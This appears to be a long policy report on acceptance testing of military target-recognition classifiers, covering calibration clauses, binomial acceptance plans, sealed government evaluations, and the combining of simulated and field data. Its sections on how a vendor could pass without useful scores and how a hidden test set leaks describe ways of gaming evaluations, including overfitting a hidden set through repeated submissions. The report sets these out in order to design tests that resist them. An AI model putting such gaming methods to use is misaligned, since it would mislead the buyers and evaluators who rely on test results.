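| Data owner | The government owns the test images, the true identities and the logged scores |
| Retest | After any change to the model, the recalibration or the image processing, with vehicles in new positions |
| Remedy | After a failure, the software stops putting launcher detections forward for attack, and the contractor corrects the fault at its own cost, with at most two further attempts |

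The clause refers to displayed scores because the network that runs on a drone may differ from the one in the vendor's laboratory. Developers often compress a network to fit a small computer, which could shift the scores even if nearly every label stays the same. The Department of Defense manual tells evaluators to consider the effects of compression.

Testers also need the numerical confidence scores. If the screen shows only "high", "medium" or "low", nobody can check calibration unless the software records the underlying score. The guidebook notes that the government sometimes can't query a model separately from the system around it, and that diagnostic recording is available only if the contract requires it. The log should include detections scored below 0.90, which take almost no resources to keep.

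The population needs particular care when the target is rare. A realistic test area might contain one launcher among a thousand vehicles, so collecting enough launchers there would take years. The guidebook says a representative sample may be "counterproductive" when a system has to work on very rare events. Adding launchers to the test solves the shortage, but it also makes the scores look better than they would in the field.

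A result of 95 percent in this test would fall to about 63 percent in a district with one launcher for every 99 other vehicles. The clause should therefore require testers to report how often launchers and other vehicles each get a launcher score of 0.90 or more, so that commanders can adjust the result for the mix of vehicles in a district.

Existing policy supports the retesting part best. Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review if the algorithms or targets of an approved autonomous weapon change substantially. That requirement may not cover recalibration, even though changing one number in the software can move thousands of scores across a threshold. The presidential memorandum is broader and directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "materially modify" a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A retest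 clause gives officials a basis for deciding whether to approve a modification.

The limit on attempts matters because a classifier can pass by luck. One that is right only 90 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing the 61-detection test. If the vendor could submit it ten times without improving it, the chance of at least one pass would be about 40 percent. With three attempts it is 14 percent, still high enough that the government should ask what the vendor changed between tests.

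The memorandum directs agencies to terminate contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies. Officials are unlikely to do this over one failed calibration test. They are more likely to switch off a function until the vendor fixes it, and the manual already directs testers to support ways of reverting to an earlier version or a safer mode.

### How the acceptance plan works

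The figure of 61 detections with two mistakes comes from the same binomial arithmetic as the earlier bounds for small tests. Each trial is one launcher label with a score of at least 0.90. The tester wants at most a 5 percent chance of accepting a classifier if no more than 90 percent of such labels are right. Several plans meet this condition, and they differ in how they treat good classifiers:

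| Labels tested | Mistakes allowed | Passes if 90% are right | Passes if 95% are right | Passes if 98% are right | Passes if 99% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 23% | 56% | 75% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 32% | 77% | 92% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 41% | 88% | 98% |
| 179 | 11 | 4.9% | 81% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The four plans protect the buyer about equally well. The 29-label plan is the cheapest, but a classifier that is right 95 percent of the time would fail it more than three times out of four, so a vendor with such a product would be foolish to accept it. With 61 labels, a classifier that is right 98 percent of the time has a good chance of passing, so that plan is a reasonable compromise for a rare target. For a common vehicle, the buyer should pay for 179 labels or more.

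The contract has to name one plan before the test begins. Suppose a tester starts with 29 labels, sees a mistake, continues to 46, sees another and continues to 61. A classifier that is right 90 percent of the time has about a 9 percent chance of passing at one of these three stages, nearly double the intended risk. Statisticians can design tests with planned stages, but each stage then needs stricter limits.

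Passing the test shows only that labels scored 0.90 or more are right at least 90 percent of the time under the test conditions. If their average score is 0.97, the scores could still overstate accuracy by up to 7 percentage points. The screen should show "0.90 or above" for every detection in the band, because the test hasn't established that a label scored 0.97 is any more reliable than one scored 0.91.

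The plan also can't support an engagement threshold of 0.99, because that would take at least 299 labels. If the buyer can't obtain that many, the contract shouldn't allow the software to propose launchers for attack based on a score of 0.99.

### How a vendor could pass without useful scores

A vendor can satisfy a calibration requirement by making its classifier's confidence scores less informative. A developer who optimizes the calibration metric in the contract may do this unintentionally.

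Take three invented vendors whose classifiers give identical labels on a test with 100 launchers and 900 other vehicles. Each classifier labels 100 objects "launcher", and 81 of the labels are right. Only the scores differ:

- Vendor A gives 60 labels a score of 0.95, and 57 are right. It gives the other 40 a score of 0.60, and 24 are right.
- Vendor B gives all 100 labels a score of 0.81.
- Vendor C gives the 10 easiest launchers a score of 0.99, and all 10 labels are right. It gives the other 90 labels a score of 0.79, and 71 are right.

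| | Vendor A | Vendor B | Vendor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE for launcher labels | 0 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Labels scored 0.90 or more | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| Launchers among them | 57 | 0 | 10 |
| Separation of right from wrong labels | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

All three would easily meet an ECE limit of 0.05. Separation is the chance that a randomly chosen right label has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. Vendor B's scores separate right labels from wrong ones no better than random scores would. An analyst with time to check 60 of the 100 detections would find 57 launchers by checking vendor A's highest-scored detections first, but only about 49 by picking at random from vendor B's list.

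A contract that only requires 90 percent of the high-scoring labels to be right could accept a classifier that gives few or no high scores. Vendor B has no high-scoring labels, so there is nothing to test, and a careless contract might treat that as a pass. All 10 of vendor C's high-scoring labels are right, but its classifier leaves 90 launchers without a high score.

The limit of 120 launchers in the draft clause prevents both tricks. To pass, a classifier must produce 61 labels scored 0.90 or more, with at least 59 of them right, before testers run out of launchers. It therefore has to give a high score to at least 59 of the 120 launchers, or 49 percent. At the rates in the table, vendor A would produce about 72 high-scoring labels, vendor C about 12 and vendor B none. Vendor A could still fail by making more than two mistakes. A classifier that is right 95 percent of the time would stay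 within that limit in only 41 percent of tests.

This is a requirement for recall (also called probability of detection), measured at the score that matters. The manual already lists recall as a metric, so program staff wouldn't have to defend an unfamiliar idea. Requiring a minimum separation would also catch vendor B, but less directly, because a classifier can rank its labels well without giving any of them a high score.

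If the launchers are well hidden, perhaps no calibrated classifier could also give high scores to the required half of the examples. The buyer could then allow 240 launchers instead of 120, which would lower the required share to about 25 percent, or decide that the classifier isn't good enough to buy. Either choice is better than accepting vendor B's scores just because their ECE was zero.

If testers pooled vehicles in the open with vehicles under nets, a vendor could give high scores only to launchers in the open and still reach 61 detections. The draft therefore requires a separate test for each condition. A vendor could also tune the scores on the test images unless the government withholds them.

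### The case against numerical clauses

Cost is the most obvious objection. At vendor A's rates, the test needs about 102 launchers to produce 61 high-scoring labels, counting each launcher once per flight. If a test range can borrow five launchers and surround them with 45 other vehicles, it needs about 21 flights, with crews moving the vehicles between flights. The second test, under nets, doubles the number of flights. Few programs would pay for this for every class of target, and no program can easily borrow five of an enemy's newest launchers. The same five launchers would also appear in every flight, so the result would partly depend on those particular vehicles.

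Testing on this scale also takes time, and the presidential memorandum directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Software teams change their models often, so a full retest after each update could leave troops using an old version while a better one is being tested. Vendors will charge for the risk of failing, and a small company whose classifier is right 95 percent of the time may decline to bid if it has a 59 percent chance of failing through bad luck.

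A subtler worry is false precision. "At least 90 percent, at 95 percent confidence" applies to a particular mix of vehicles at two sites, not to the product in general. An enemy who builds decoys can make it irrelevant within weeks. People who know this may prefer a broader judgment, and there are serious methods for reaching one. Jin (2025) proposes claims-based assurance, in which developers support explicit claims about a system with evidence. The framework aims to let the Pentagon field AI swiftly "without overlooking critical risks".

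The objection about cost is right for many classes, but a buyer can answer it by narrowing the clause instead of making it vague. The buyer can require the full test only for the one or two targets for which a wrong score would do the most harm, and can match the permitted use to the evidence. Fourteen launcher labels without a mistake show that at least 80 percent of such labels are right, which is enough for software that sorts images for analysts. The contract could let the military field the classifier for that purpose immediately and require more evidence before the software puts any launcher forward for attack. Troops would get the system early, and the vendor would have a reason to help find more launchers.

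Retesting after updates can follow the same rule. A new version could go straight to the analysts, while the targeting software kept the old version until the new one passed the test. Skipping the test may not save much time. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators learn not to trust a model if nobody has mapped how it fails, and then bypass it in the field.

The number can suggest false precision if people quote it without its conditions. The draft clause lists those conditions beside the number: the sites, sensor angles and mix of vehicles. A clause that requires only "well calibrated" confidence has the same limits but leaves them unstated. Claims-based assurance also needs a number. A claim such as "launcher scores above 0.90 are safe to act on" needs evidence, and somebody has to decide how many mistakes in how many trials would refute it. It is better to decide this before the test,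 when neither side knows who will benefit from the answer.

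## Independent tests on data the vendor has not seen

A contract can set a good acceptance test, but the result also depends on who holds the test images. A vendor may honestly report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01 on 5,000 of its own images, and the buyer will still know little about how well calibrated the classifier is on anyone else's.

### Why a vendor's own figure is weak evidence

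The vendor may have used the same images for recalibration and testing. One recalibration method sorts held-out detections into bins by score and replaces the scores in each bin with the share of labels that were right. If 19 of 20 launcher labels in the top bin were right, every later launcher label in that bin gets a score of 0.95. If the vendor then measures ECE on the same images with the same bins, it will be exactly zero, however bad the classifier is. A classifier that is right only 85 percent of the time would get at least 19 of 20 labels right in about 18 percent of samples that size, and a score of 0.95 would be ten percentage points too high.

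A careful vendor keeps separate images for the test, but it still makes choices after seeing the results. It can try several recalibration methods and several sets of bins, then report the lowest error. It also chooses the test conditions, and in the car radar experiment every recalibration method looked far better in the familiar scene than in the new one. A vendor that knows which metric the buyer will read can tune the scores to it, as the hypothetical vendor did by giving every launcher label a score of 0.81.

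This can happen without dishonesty, since a company with images from one test range will report results from that range. The company's calibration figure is most informative when it is bad, because a classifier that is overconfident on images its developer picked will probably do no better on the buyer's images.

### The rules on withheld data

The main US rules are in Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024). It describes four kinds of dataset:

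| Dataset | Where the images come from | Does the developer have it? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Real sensors, simulation or both | Yes | Teaching the model |
| Validation | Same population as the training data | Yes | Tuning the model's settings |
| Test | Possibly the same population again | Yes, shared with testers | Assessing the finished model |
| Independent test | No instance in common with the other three | No | Assessing operational performance |

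The manual doesn't mention recalibration or assign a dataset to it. Developers will probably recalibrate on the validation set, which they already use for tuning. An ECE measured on that set is then circular, because the confidence scores were adjusted to fit the same data. The shared test set is better, but a developer who holds it can compare twenty recalibration methods on it and deliver the one that scores best. Only the independent set can properly confirm that the confidence scores are calibrated.

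"No common instance" is a weak rule if testers read it narrowly, because it would allow one frame of a video in the training data and the next, almost identical frame in the independent set. Testers should separate the datasets by vehicle, site and date. The manual offers some support for this, since it suggests judging a test partly by how much its data differ from the training data.

The independent set must represent real operations, but it must also contain unfamiliar examples and allow for faulty inputs. These aims conflict when testers measure calibration, because if they add many deliberately strange images, the overall expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration on a mix that no unit will encounter. Testers should report ECE separately for ordinary and strange images.

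The manual tells the program manager to work with the test organizations to establish a "trusted agent", who helps develop and maintain the test datasets. The operational testers must work with this agent to "withhold and reserve" data for their own tests. The manual doesn't specify who the agent should be. Giving the program manager such a large part in the choice seems odd, since program managers are responsible for getting the system delivered. An agent who reports to the test organization would be safer.

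Testers need to see the vendor's data as well. The manual calls for them to help write contracts that secure access to the developer's computing environment, training and validation datasets, trained models and training methods, in enough detail to check the developer's own results. Testers need the training images to confirm that the independent set does not overlap with them. The manual does not list the images used for recalibration or the resulting correction, such as the temperature, so a contract should name both.

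Programs may not always get this access. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about an October 2026 GAO report, the Air Force responded that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics.

### How a sealed evaluation runs

In a sealed evaluation, the vendor sends its model to the tester, who never releases the test data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched such a program, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. The program is civilian and does not test military target recognition, but its procedure would suit such a test.

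Under the road map from NIST (2026), data providers submit a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it, while model providers submit AI models. NIST tests the models in order of arrival in its own closed environment, then publishes each model's name, scores and a measure of their uncertainty. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, any model that works with the program's software interface can enter. NIST protects the submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, so a military buyer couldn't use the program for classified images.

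NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, all of which take images and text as input:

| Subject | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices) | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Public safety events | 3,000 | Weighted cost of detection errors |

The models answer in text, and none of the three metrics measures calibration. The quantum-dot test comes closest, because its mean squared error would work like a Brier score if a model answered with probabilities.

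At launch, NIST had results for one example model. NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives the model's average error rate on the genome test as 0.5606, with a 95 percent interval from 0.5492 to 0.5721. A program that always gave the same answer would have an error rate of 0.50, so 10,000 trials were enough to show that the model did worse.

NIST could collect confidence scores without much trouble, since it has done so before. A video-search test from NIST (2011) required a probability between 0 and 1 that an event was present in each clip, and a threshold for reporting it. Anyone who has those probabilities and the true answers can draw a reliability diagram.

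NIST's *ActEV TRECVID Evaluation Plan* (2019) describes a sealed test in which NIST ran the entrants' software on its own hardware to find 37 kinds of activity in long videos. In NIST's face recognition tests, which have a longer record, developers hand over compiled software and NIST runs it on photographs they haven't seen. The face recognition tests show that commercial companies will submit valuable software to a government laboratory. They are less helpful on calibration, because face recognition software usually gives a similarity score for two photographs, not the probability that they show the same person.

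### How a hidden test set leaks

A vendor can learn about hidden images from its test results without seeing them. Suppose a classifier labels 40 objects in the hidden images as launchers, each with a score of 0.97, and 36 of the labels are right. The tester reports that the scores are 0.07 too high. The vendor lowers them to 0.90 and resubmits the classifier, and the measured error is now zero.

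The new score is probably better than the old one, so recalibrating was reasonable. But the second result is not evidence of calibration, because the vendor used the hidden set to recalibrate. With 36 of 40 images classified correctly, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share correct runs from 76 to 97 percent, and running the same images again can't narrow it.

With more submissions, a vendor can make a worthless classifier look good. Suppose half the images in a hidden set show launchers and half show trucks. The vendor writes a program that answers "launcher" or "truck" based on arbitrary arithmetic on the pixel values. Its answers are effectively random, but it always gives the same answer for the same image. The vendor submits 101 such programs and receives the accuracy of each. It then reverses the answers of every program that scored below 50 percent and combines all 101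 by majority vote.

By luck, each program was slightly better than chance on the hidden images after any reversal, and the vote adds up those small advantages:

| Hidden images | Accuracy of the vote on hidden images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90% | 50% |
| 100 | 79% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 53% | 50% |

With 100 hidden images, the vendor could attach a score of 0.79 to every label and appear almost perfectly calibrated, but on new images the scores would be 29 percentage points too high. The smallest test sets leak the most, so the problem is worse for rare targets, which have few test images.

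Real vendors don't submit random programs, but a vendor does a milder version of the same thing if it keeps every change that raised its result and drops every change that lowered it. The risk also grows when organizers reuse a test set. NIST's *Draft ActEV SRL Eval Plan 2024* (2024) describes a video challenge that uses the same test set as four earlier challenges since 2022. Participants could download the videos and run their software on their own machines, so nothing physically stopped them from watching the videos and adjusting their software to suit.

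The simplest remedy is to limit the number of submissions. Giving less detailed results also helps. Suppose the tester reports only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass. Every earlier result is "fail", so the vendor could have listed all the versions it would submit before the first test, without any influence from the hidden images. The chance of wrongly passing at some point is therefore at most the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of wrongly passing on a single attempt.

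A buyer who wants to allow ten attempts and keep the total risk at 5 percent can accept a risk of 0.5 percent on each attempt. An error-free test then needs 51 labels instead of 29 to show that at least 90 percent of labels are right. The tester can use the same 51 images every time if each version produces a qualifying label on all of them.

The drawback is that a vendor that fails doesn't learn why. Testers can use the manual's shared test set to give feedback, discussing mistakes on those images freely while giving only a verdict on the independent ones.

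Fresh images are the most complete remedy, because earlier results reveal nothing specific about them. The manual calls for the independent set to grow over time, but adding new images to old ones only reduces the effect of the leak without removing it. If testers add 20 new launcher detections to 100 old ones, they should also report the results for the 20 separately. Even if all 20 are labeled correctly, that result shows only that at least 86 percent of such labels are right.

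### Why rare targets use up fresh data

Testers can photograph more trucks whenever they need more images, but there might be only 120 independent images of a rare launcher. For any one version of the classifier, each image can be used for only one of training, recalibration or hidden testing.

If each hidden image yields one launcher label and every label is correct, hiding 80 images instead of 40 raises the minimum accuracy the test can demonstrate from 92.8 to 96.3 percent. It also leaves the vendor only 40 images for training and recalibration. The vendor will reasonably want more, because those images might improve the classifier more than they improve the buyer's knowledge of it. The split should depend on the intended use. The vendor should get most of these images if the software only sorts images for analysts, but the testers should keep more if it nominates launchers for attack.

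After a test, the vendor can train on the test set. But if the target is rare, testers may have no data to replace it, so they have a strong reason to prefer pass-or-fail results, which reveal less about the test set than detailed scores do.

Testers who have access to the vendor's training method can partly work around the shortage. Suppose the available images show five launchers. Testers can train the network on four of them, test it on the fifth, and repeat this until each launcher has been the test case once. Every image is then used for testing, and no network is tested on a vehicle it was trained on. However, this produces five retrained networks, each with its own confidence scores, so it tests the vendor's method rather than the delivered network. It also covers only five vehicles, however many images there are.

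### Who can run these tests

CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* lists a Pentagon program, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, that provides products for testing models and for making tests reproducible and traceable. Such software can speed up a calibration test, but it can't supply the labelled images of launchers that the test requires.

In March 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for an "evaluation harness", a common system for running any vendor's model through government tests. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* that the harness should favor no vendor or design, simulate degraded networks and launch automated attacks on the models. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026) adds that the harness must work on secret and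 top secret data, which AITE can't handle, and that the accompanying benchmarks need "gaming resistance".

Neither article mentions calibration, which testers could measure with the finished harness only if it stores the confidence score beside every label.

Staff are harder to find. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) describes the CDAO's Responsible AI Division as responsible for building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the division had filled only 3 of its 10 authorized posts by February 2026. As of April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete. According to Bot Mutiny, GAO also found that the CDAO was unlikely to fill the vacancies during its current restructuring.

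The ten posts include one for an AI ethicist, so the vacancies don't show how many people can check a classifier's scores. Still, the department had reported 378 uses of AI by February, and three people can't look closely at many of them.

The cuts at the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation went deeper. Scanlon reports that in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30. GAO's table totals 89 posts before the cuts, but it also shows 30 afterwards, with a recovery to 45 by January 2026. The office also closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies. Its oversight list fell from 265 programs to 173 in a year, partly because some programs finished testing or the Pentagon canceled them.

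The office mainly oversees the services' testers, so these cuts don't prevent a service from running a sealed test of its own, but they make it less likely that anyone outside the service will notice if it doesn't. GAO found that a work stoppage on a support contract disrupted access to the office's test data for about two months, and it asks whether the Pentagon needs its own repository instead of one that a contractor manages. A hidden test set needs a secure, permanent repository of that kind.

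Meanwhile, demand for testing is growing. Kane and Chaudhry point out that in May 2026 the Pentagon went from one approved vendor of frontier models on its most highly classified networks to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or infrastructure. Those vendors don't sell radar classifiers, but evaluating their models may require the same testers.

### When the government's own data mislead

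Withholding test data keeps the vendor from tuning its classifier to them, but it doesn't fix flaws in the data. MSTAR came from a government program, and withholding its test images would not have stopped networks from using the grass around the vehicles as a shortcut.

A hidden set can also be out of date, for example if the enemy has since fielded a new version of the launcher. Some of its recorded identities may also be wrong. If 3 percent are wrong, a classifier that is right 99 percent of the time will appear to be right only about 96 percent of the time, and testers will wrongly call its scores of 0.99 overconfident. NIST warns entrants not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, and a military test report should include the same warning.

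Secrecy makes such faults harder to find. Shaya and others found the problem with the grass because they had access to the MSTAR images. Few people will examine a sealed set, so its owners have to look for shortcuts themselves. They can repeat Shaya's experiment on a copy of the hidden images. If a network identifies the vehicles from the ground alone far more often than chance, the testers need better images before they can trust any calibration result from that set.

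## Combining simulation, laboratory and field results

Independent testers with only 40 detections of a rare launcher from field tests will want to use other results too. The vendor may have thousands of simulated images, a laboratory may have measured how the launcher reflects radar, and units in the field may have logged detections. Pooling these results gives a much more precise estimate of calibration than the field tests alone, but the simulated trials usually outnumber the rest so heavily that they largely determine the estimate.

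### What each source contributes

A simulator can show a launcher at any angle, in any weather and beside any other vehicle. In operational testing, simulation can stand in for enemy targets that testers can't obtain, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024). Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, think an AI system may need thousands of simulated test cases to build statistical confidence, and no test range could stage that many.

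Adding more simulated images doesn't remove a simulator's bias. If the simulator makes every launcher slightly too bright, the added images will have the same error.

In laboratory and range tests, testers know what each target is and can change one thing at a time, so they can find out what caused a mistake. But a range has little of the clutter of a real town. The manual also lets testers check a simulator in parts, for example by measuring a launcher's reflections in a laboratory when they can't test the whole scene.

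Field records come from real conditions, including worn sensors and an enemy who hides things, but the military learns the true identity of only some of the recorded objects.

### What has to match

Pooling simulation, laboratory and field results assumes that every trial measures the same thing. Here, a trial is one detection labelled "launcher" with a score above 0.95, and an error is a trial in which the object isn't a launcher. All the sources therefore need the same version of the network, with the same recalibration and image processing. They also need the same mix of launchers and look-alikes, because the network can't mistake farm machinery for a launcher in a simulated district that has none. The trials should be independent too, but 2,000 renderings of one 3D model are not, and neither are 500 frames of one vehicle.

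A tester can arrange, or at least check, all of this, but will find it much harder to establish that the classifier misclassifies simulated scenes as often as real ones.

### How much a simulated trial is worth

Suppose the classifier makes 2 errors in 40 field trials and 20 errors in 2,000 simulated ones. A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior, a statement of how likely each error rate seemed before the test. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. If each simulated trial counts as a fraction w of a field trial, the estimate is

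Estimated error rate = (1 + field errors + w × simulated errors) / (2 + field trials + w × simulated trials)

With w = 1/20, the simulated results count as 1 error in 100 trials, so the estimate is (1 + 2 + 1)/(2 + 40 + 100), or 2.8 percent. The first 1 in the numerator and the 2 in the denominator come from the uniform prior.

| Weight of a simulated trial | Estimated error rate | 95% chance that the rate is below | Chance that the rate is below 5% |
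|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (field data only) | 7.1% | 14.6% | 34% |
| 1/20 | 2.8% | 5.4% | 93% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.5% | over 99.9% |

A buyer who can tolerate an error rate of 5 percent would reject the classifier based on the first row and accept it based on the last, although the test results are the same. A weight of only one-eightieth is enough to bring the estimate below 5 percent. A vendor who picks the weight after seeing the results can therefore get almost any estimate between 1 and 7 percent.

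The field results are too few to determine the weight by themselves, so separate evidence is needed. If the true field rate were 1 percent, as in the simulation, two or more errors in 40 trials would happen about 6 percent of the time. The usual 5 percent test therefore wouldn't reject the simulator's rate, but it wouldn't reject a true rate of 12 percent either.

### Evidence for the weight

The most direct evidence comes from paired scenes, in which testers record a launcher on a range, simulate the same launcher on the same ground at the same angle, and compare the classifier's labels and confidence scores for the two. The SAMPLE radar images are paired this way, although the simulations used unusually good information about the vehicles.

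Under the U.S. Department of Defense's simulation manual, the operational test agency, not the vendor, decides whether to accredit a simulator for operational testing, and only for a stated use. A simulator good enough for training radar operators may be useless for measuring confidence scores. Nobody may validate a simulator on data used to build or tune it, and the live data must be directly comparable with the simulated runs. Without live data, the agency may have to refuse accreditation. The plan must also list the outputs that testers will compare with reality. For calibration, that list has to include the confidence score, because a classifier could give nearly all the same labels in simulation as in live tests but with scores that are too high.

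The U.S. Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) explains how to make the comparison. One method fits a regression to the live and simulated results together, which can show that they agree in the open but not under nets. Another checks predicted probabilities against pass-or-fail outcomes. The tester runs the simulator many times for each planned scene to get a probability p that the classifier's label will be right, then stages the scene and records the outcome o, which is 1 if the label was right and 0 if it was wrong. Spiegelhalter's statistic summarizes the agreement:

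Z = Σ (o − p)(1 − 2p) / √(Σ (1 − 2p)² × p(1 − p))

A Z above about 2 or below about −2 is evidence that the simulator's probabilities are wrong. If the simulator predicts 0.95 for each of 40 scenes and the classifier gets 5 wrong, Z is 2.2 and the simulator fails. With 4 wrong, Z is 1.5 and the simulator passes, even though the classifier made twice as many errors as predicted. As with classifiers, a small test can pass a bad simulator.

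The guidebook also covers calibration curves and the Brier score. So the Pentagon has official instructions for checking calibration, but they are written for simulators, and its manual on testing AI doesn't mention calibration.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, describes a simulator that researchers checked against more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a robot's control software. The survey warns that such agreement between simulated and real results holds only for the software and measures tested. If the same is true of target classifiers, a retrained network needs new paired results from simulation and real trials.

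### Estimating the gap from other vehicles

A hierarchical model can help when there are few pairs for the launcher but many for common vehicles. It lets the gap between simulation and reality vary by vehicle type, and estimates the gap's typical size and spread.

Suppose the odds of an error on real images are typically three times the odds on simulated ones, and between 1.5 and 6 times for nine vehicle types in ten. If the launcher's simulated error rate is 1 percent, the odds are 1 to 99. Tripling them gives 1 to 33, so the best guess for its real error rate is 2.9 percent, with a likely range of 1.5 to 5.7 percent.

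That range carries about as much information as 200 real trials. The 2,000 simulated trials should therefore get a weight of about one-tenth, and adding the 2 errors in 40 field trials gives an estimate of about 3.5 percent. If the vendor simulated 200,000 images instead, they would still carry only about as much information as 200 real trials, because the uncertainty comes from the gap between simulation and the field, not from the number of images. Calculating the weight this way is better than picking one, because no fixed weight can be right for every size of simulation.

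The weak point is the assumption that the launcher's gap resembles the others. A developer can measure its own army's trucks in detail but may have to model an enemy launcher from photographs. The spread of the gaps is also uncertain when it is estimated from only a handful of common vehicles. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), a report for the Pentagon's test office, suggests using Bayesian calibration and error modeling to account for differences between models and reality. It lists how to choose probability distributions when data are sparse as an open research question.

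### Prediction-powered inference

There is a way to use cheap data without choosing a weight in advance. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, corrects a large number of cheap labels with a small number of true ones. The cheap labels might come from a simulator, a second network or an analyst working fast. The estimate of the share correct is

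Estimate = average cheap label over all detections + average of (true label − cheap label) over the checked detections

Suppose a second network checks the classifier's output on 2,000 field detections and marks about 94 percent as correct. Testers establish the truth for another 100 detections, chosen at random. The second network marks 93 of these as correct, but only 89 are, and the 4 extra are its only mistakes. It therefore overestimates accuracy by 0.04 on this sample. Subtracting that from 0.94 gives an estimate of 0.90, with a standard error of 0.020. The 100 true labels alone would have given 0.89, with a standard error of 0.031. Testers would have needed about 220 true labels to match the combined estimate's standard error.

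Even if the second network had been very inaccurate, the correction would have removed its bias, though the testers would have gained no precision. But the checked detections must be a random sample of the same population, so the testers can't check only the objects that the military struck. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the predictions must be independent of the data used for the estimate, so the second network can't have trained on those 100 true labels. The method improves precision only if the differences between the true labels and the second network's labels vary less than the true labels do.

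Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tried this with a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. Each test paired 60 real trials with simulated versions of them, and added hundreds or thousands of further simulations:

| Robot software and task | Correlation between real and simulated results | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
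| Trained on one object, tested on many | 0.72 | over 25% |
| General-purpose, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| General-purpose, three easier positions | −0.05 | none |

The second and third rows used the same robot, software and simulator. Leaving out one difficult starting position made the simulation worthless for this purpose. In the second test, the interval stopped shrinking after about 5,000 simulations, and running up to 50,000 did not narrow it further. The extra simulated objects in that test also came from a different collection than the real ones, so the requirement for a single population held only approximately.

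*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023), a later version of the method, addresses the case of poor predictions. It sets how much the estimate relies on the predictions, from not at all to fully, using a weight like w but calculated from the data.

Reducing the number of trials by a quarter helps, but it wouldn't make it practical to test a rare target, because supporting a score of 0.99 would still take about 224 error-free trials instead of 299. For rare mistakes, there may be no reduction. If simulation and reality agree in all 40 of a tester's pairs, they could still disagree in up to 7.2 percent of scenes, at the 95 percent statistical confidence level. Adding that to a simulated error rate of 1 percent gives a limit of about 8 percent, which is no better than the limit from 40 error-free field trials alone.

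### Recalibrating on simulated images

A vendor might also recalibrate with simulated images. *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues, 2026) tested this on software for a four-legged rescue robot. ("SAR" here means search and rescue, not radar.) The study compared realistic computer images of a disaster-training arena with photographs of the same arena. One network sorted small patches of ground into four kinds of terrain. The other, a segmenter, labelled individual pixels and left a pixel blank if its score was too low.

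They fitted three corrections on simulated images only. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of each class, and isotonic regression fits any curve that never falls. The table gives the ECE:

| Correction | Terrain, simulated | Terrain, real | Segmenter, simulated | Segmenter, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.385 | 0.403 | 0.448 | 0.035 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.055 | 0.067 | 0.201 | 0.642 |
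| Platt scaling | 0.046 | 0.073 | 0.301 | 0.245 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.044 | 0.071 | 0.301 | 0.248 |

Recalibrating the terrain network on simulated images worked well because the network was badly overconfident by almost the same amount on simulated and real images. The small rise from 0.385 to 0.403 may be due to chance. It appears statistically significant if each of the thousands of patches counts as an independent trial, but it was not significant when the researchers resampled whole images, of which they had only 52 simulated and 72 real.

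The segmenter labelled only 1 percent of the real pixels, compared with 6 percent of the simulated ones, and the real pixels it labelled were easy. This makes it look far better on real photographs, where 98.5 percent of the pixels that the researchers could score were right. Temperature scaling then made calibration on real photographs much worse, because the temperature fitted to the simulated images, about 19, pushed the scores far below the accuracy.

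A vendor with only simulated images couldn't have told these two cases apart, because temperature scaling reduced the simulated error of both networks. In the terrain network, the gap between simulated and real error also differed between classes. From simulation to reality, the error rose by 7 percentage points for bare ground and fell by about 2 for wood, so a gap measured on trucks may not apply to launchers. The tests used one arena and ordinary cameras, so the sizes of the errors don't transfer to radar.

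### An assurance case for one claim

An assurance case organizes everything a buyer knows into an argument, since no formula can combine items such as a range test, a simulator that matches reality at three angles, and a promise that nobody will alter the software. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the Pentagon's claims-based framework, which has three phases. Developers first state the claims and decide what evidence would support them. They then test, fix problems and submit the case for review. After fielding, they maintain the case.

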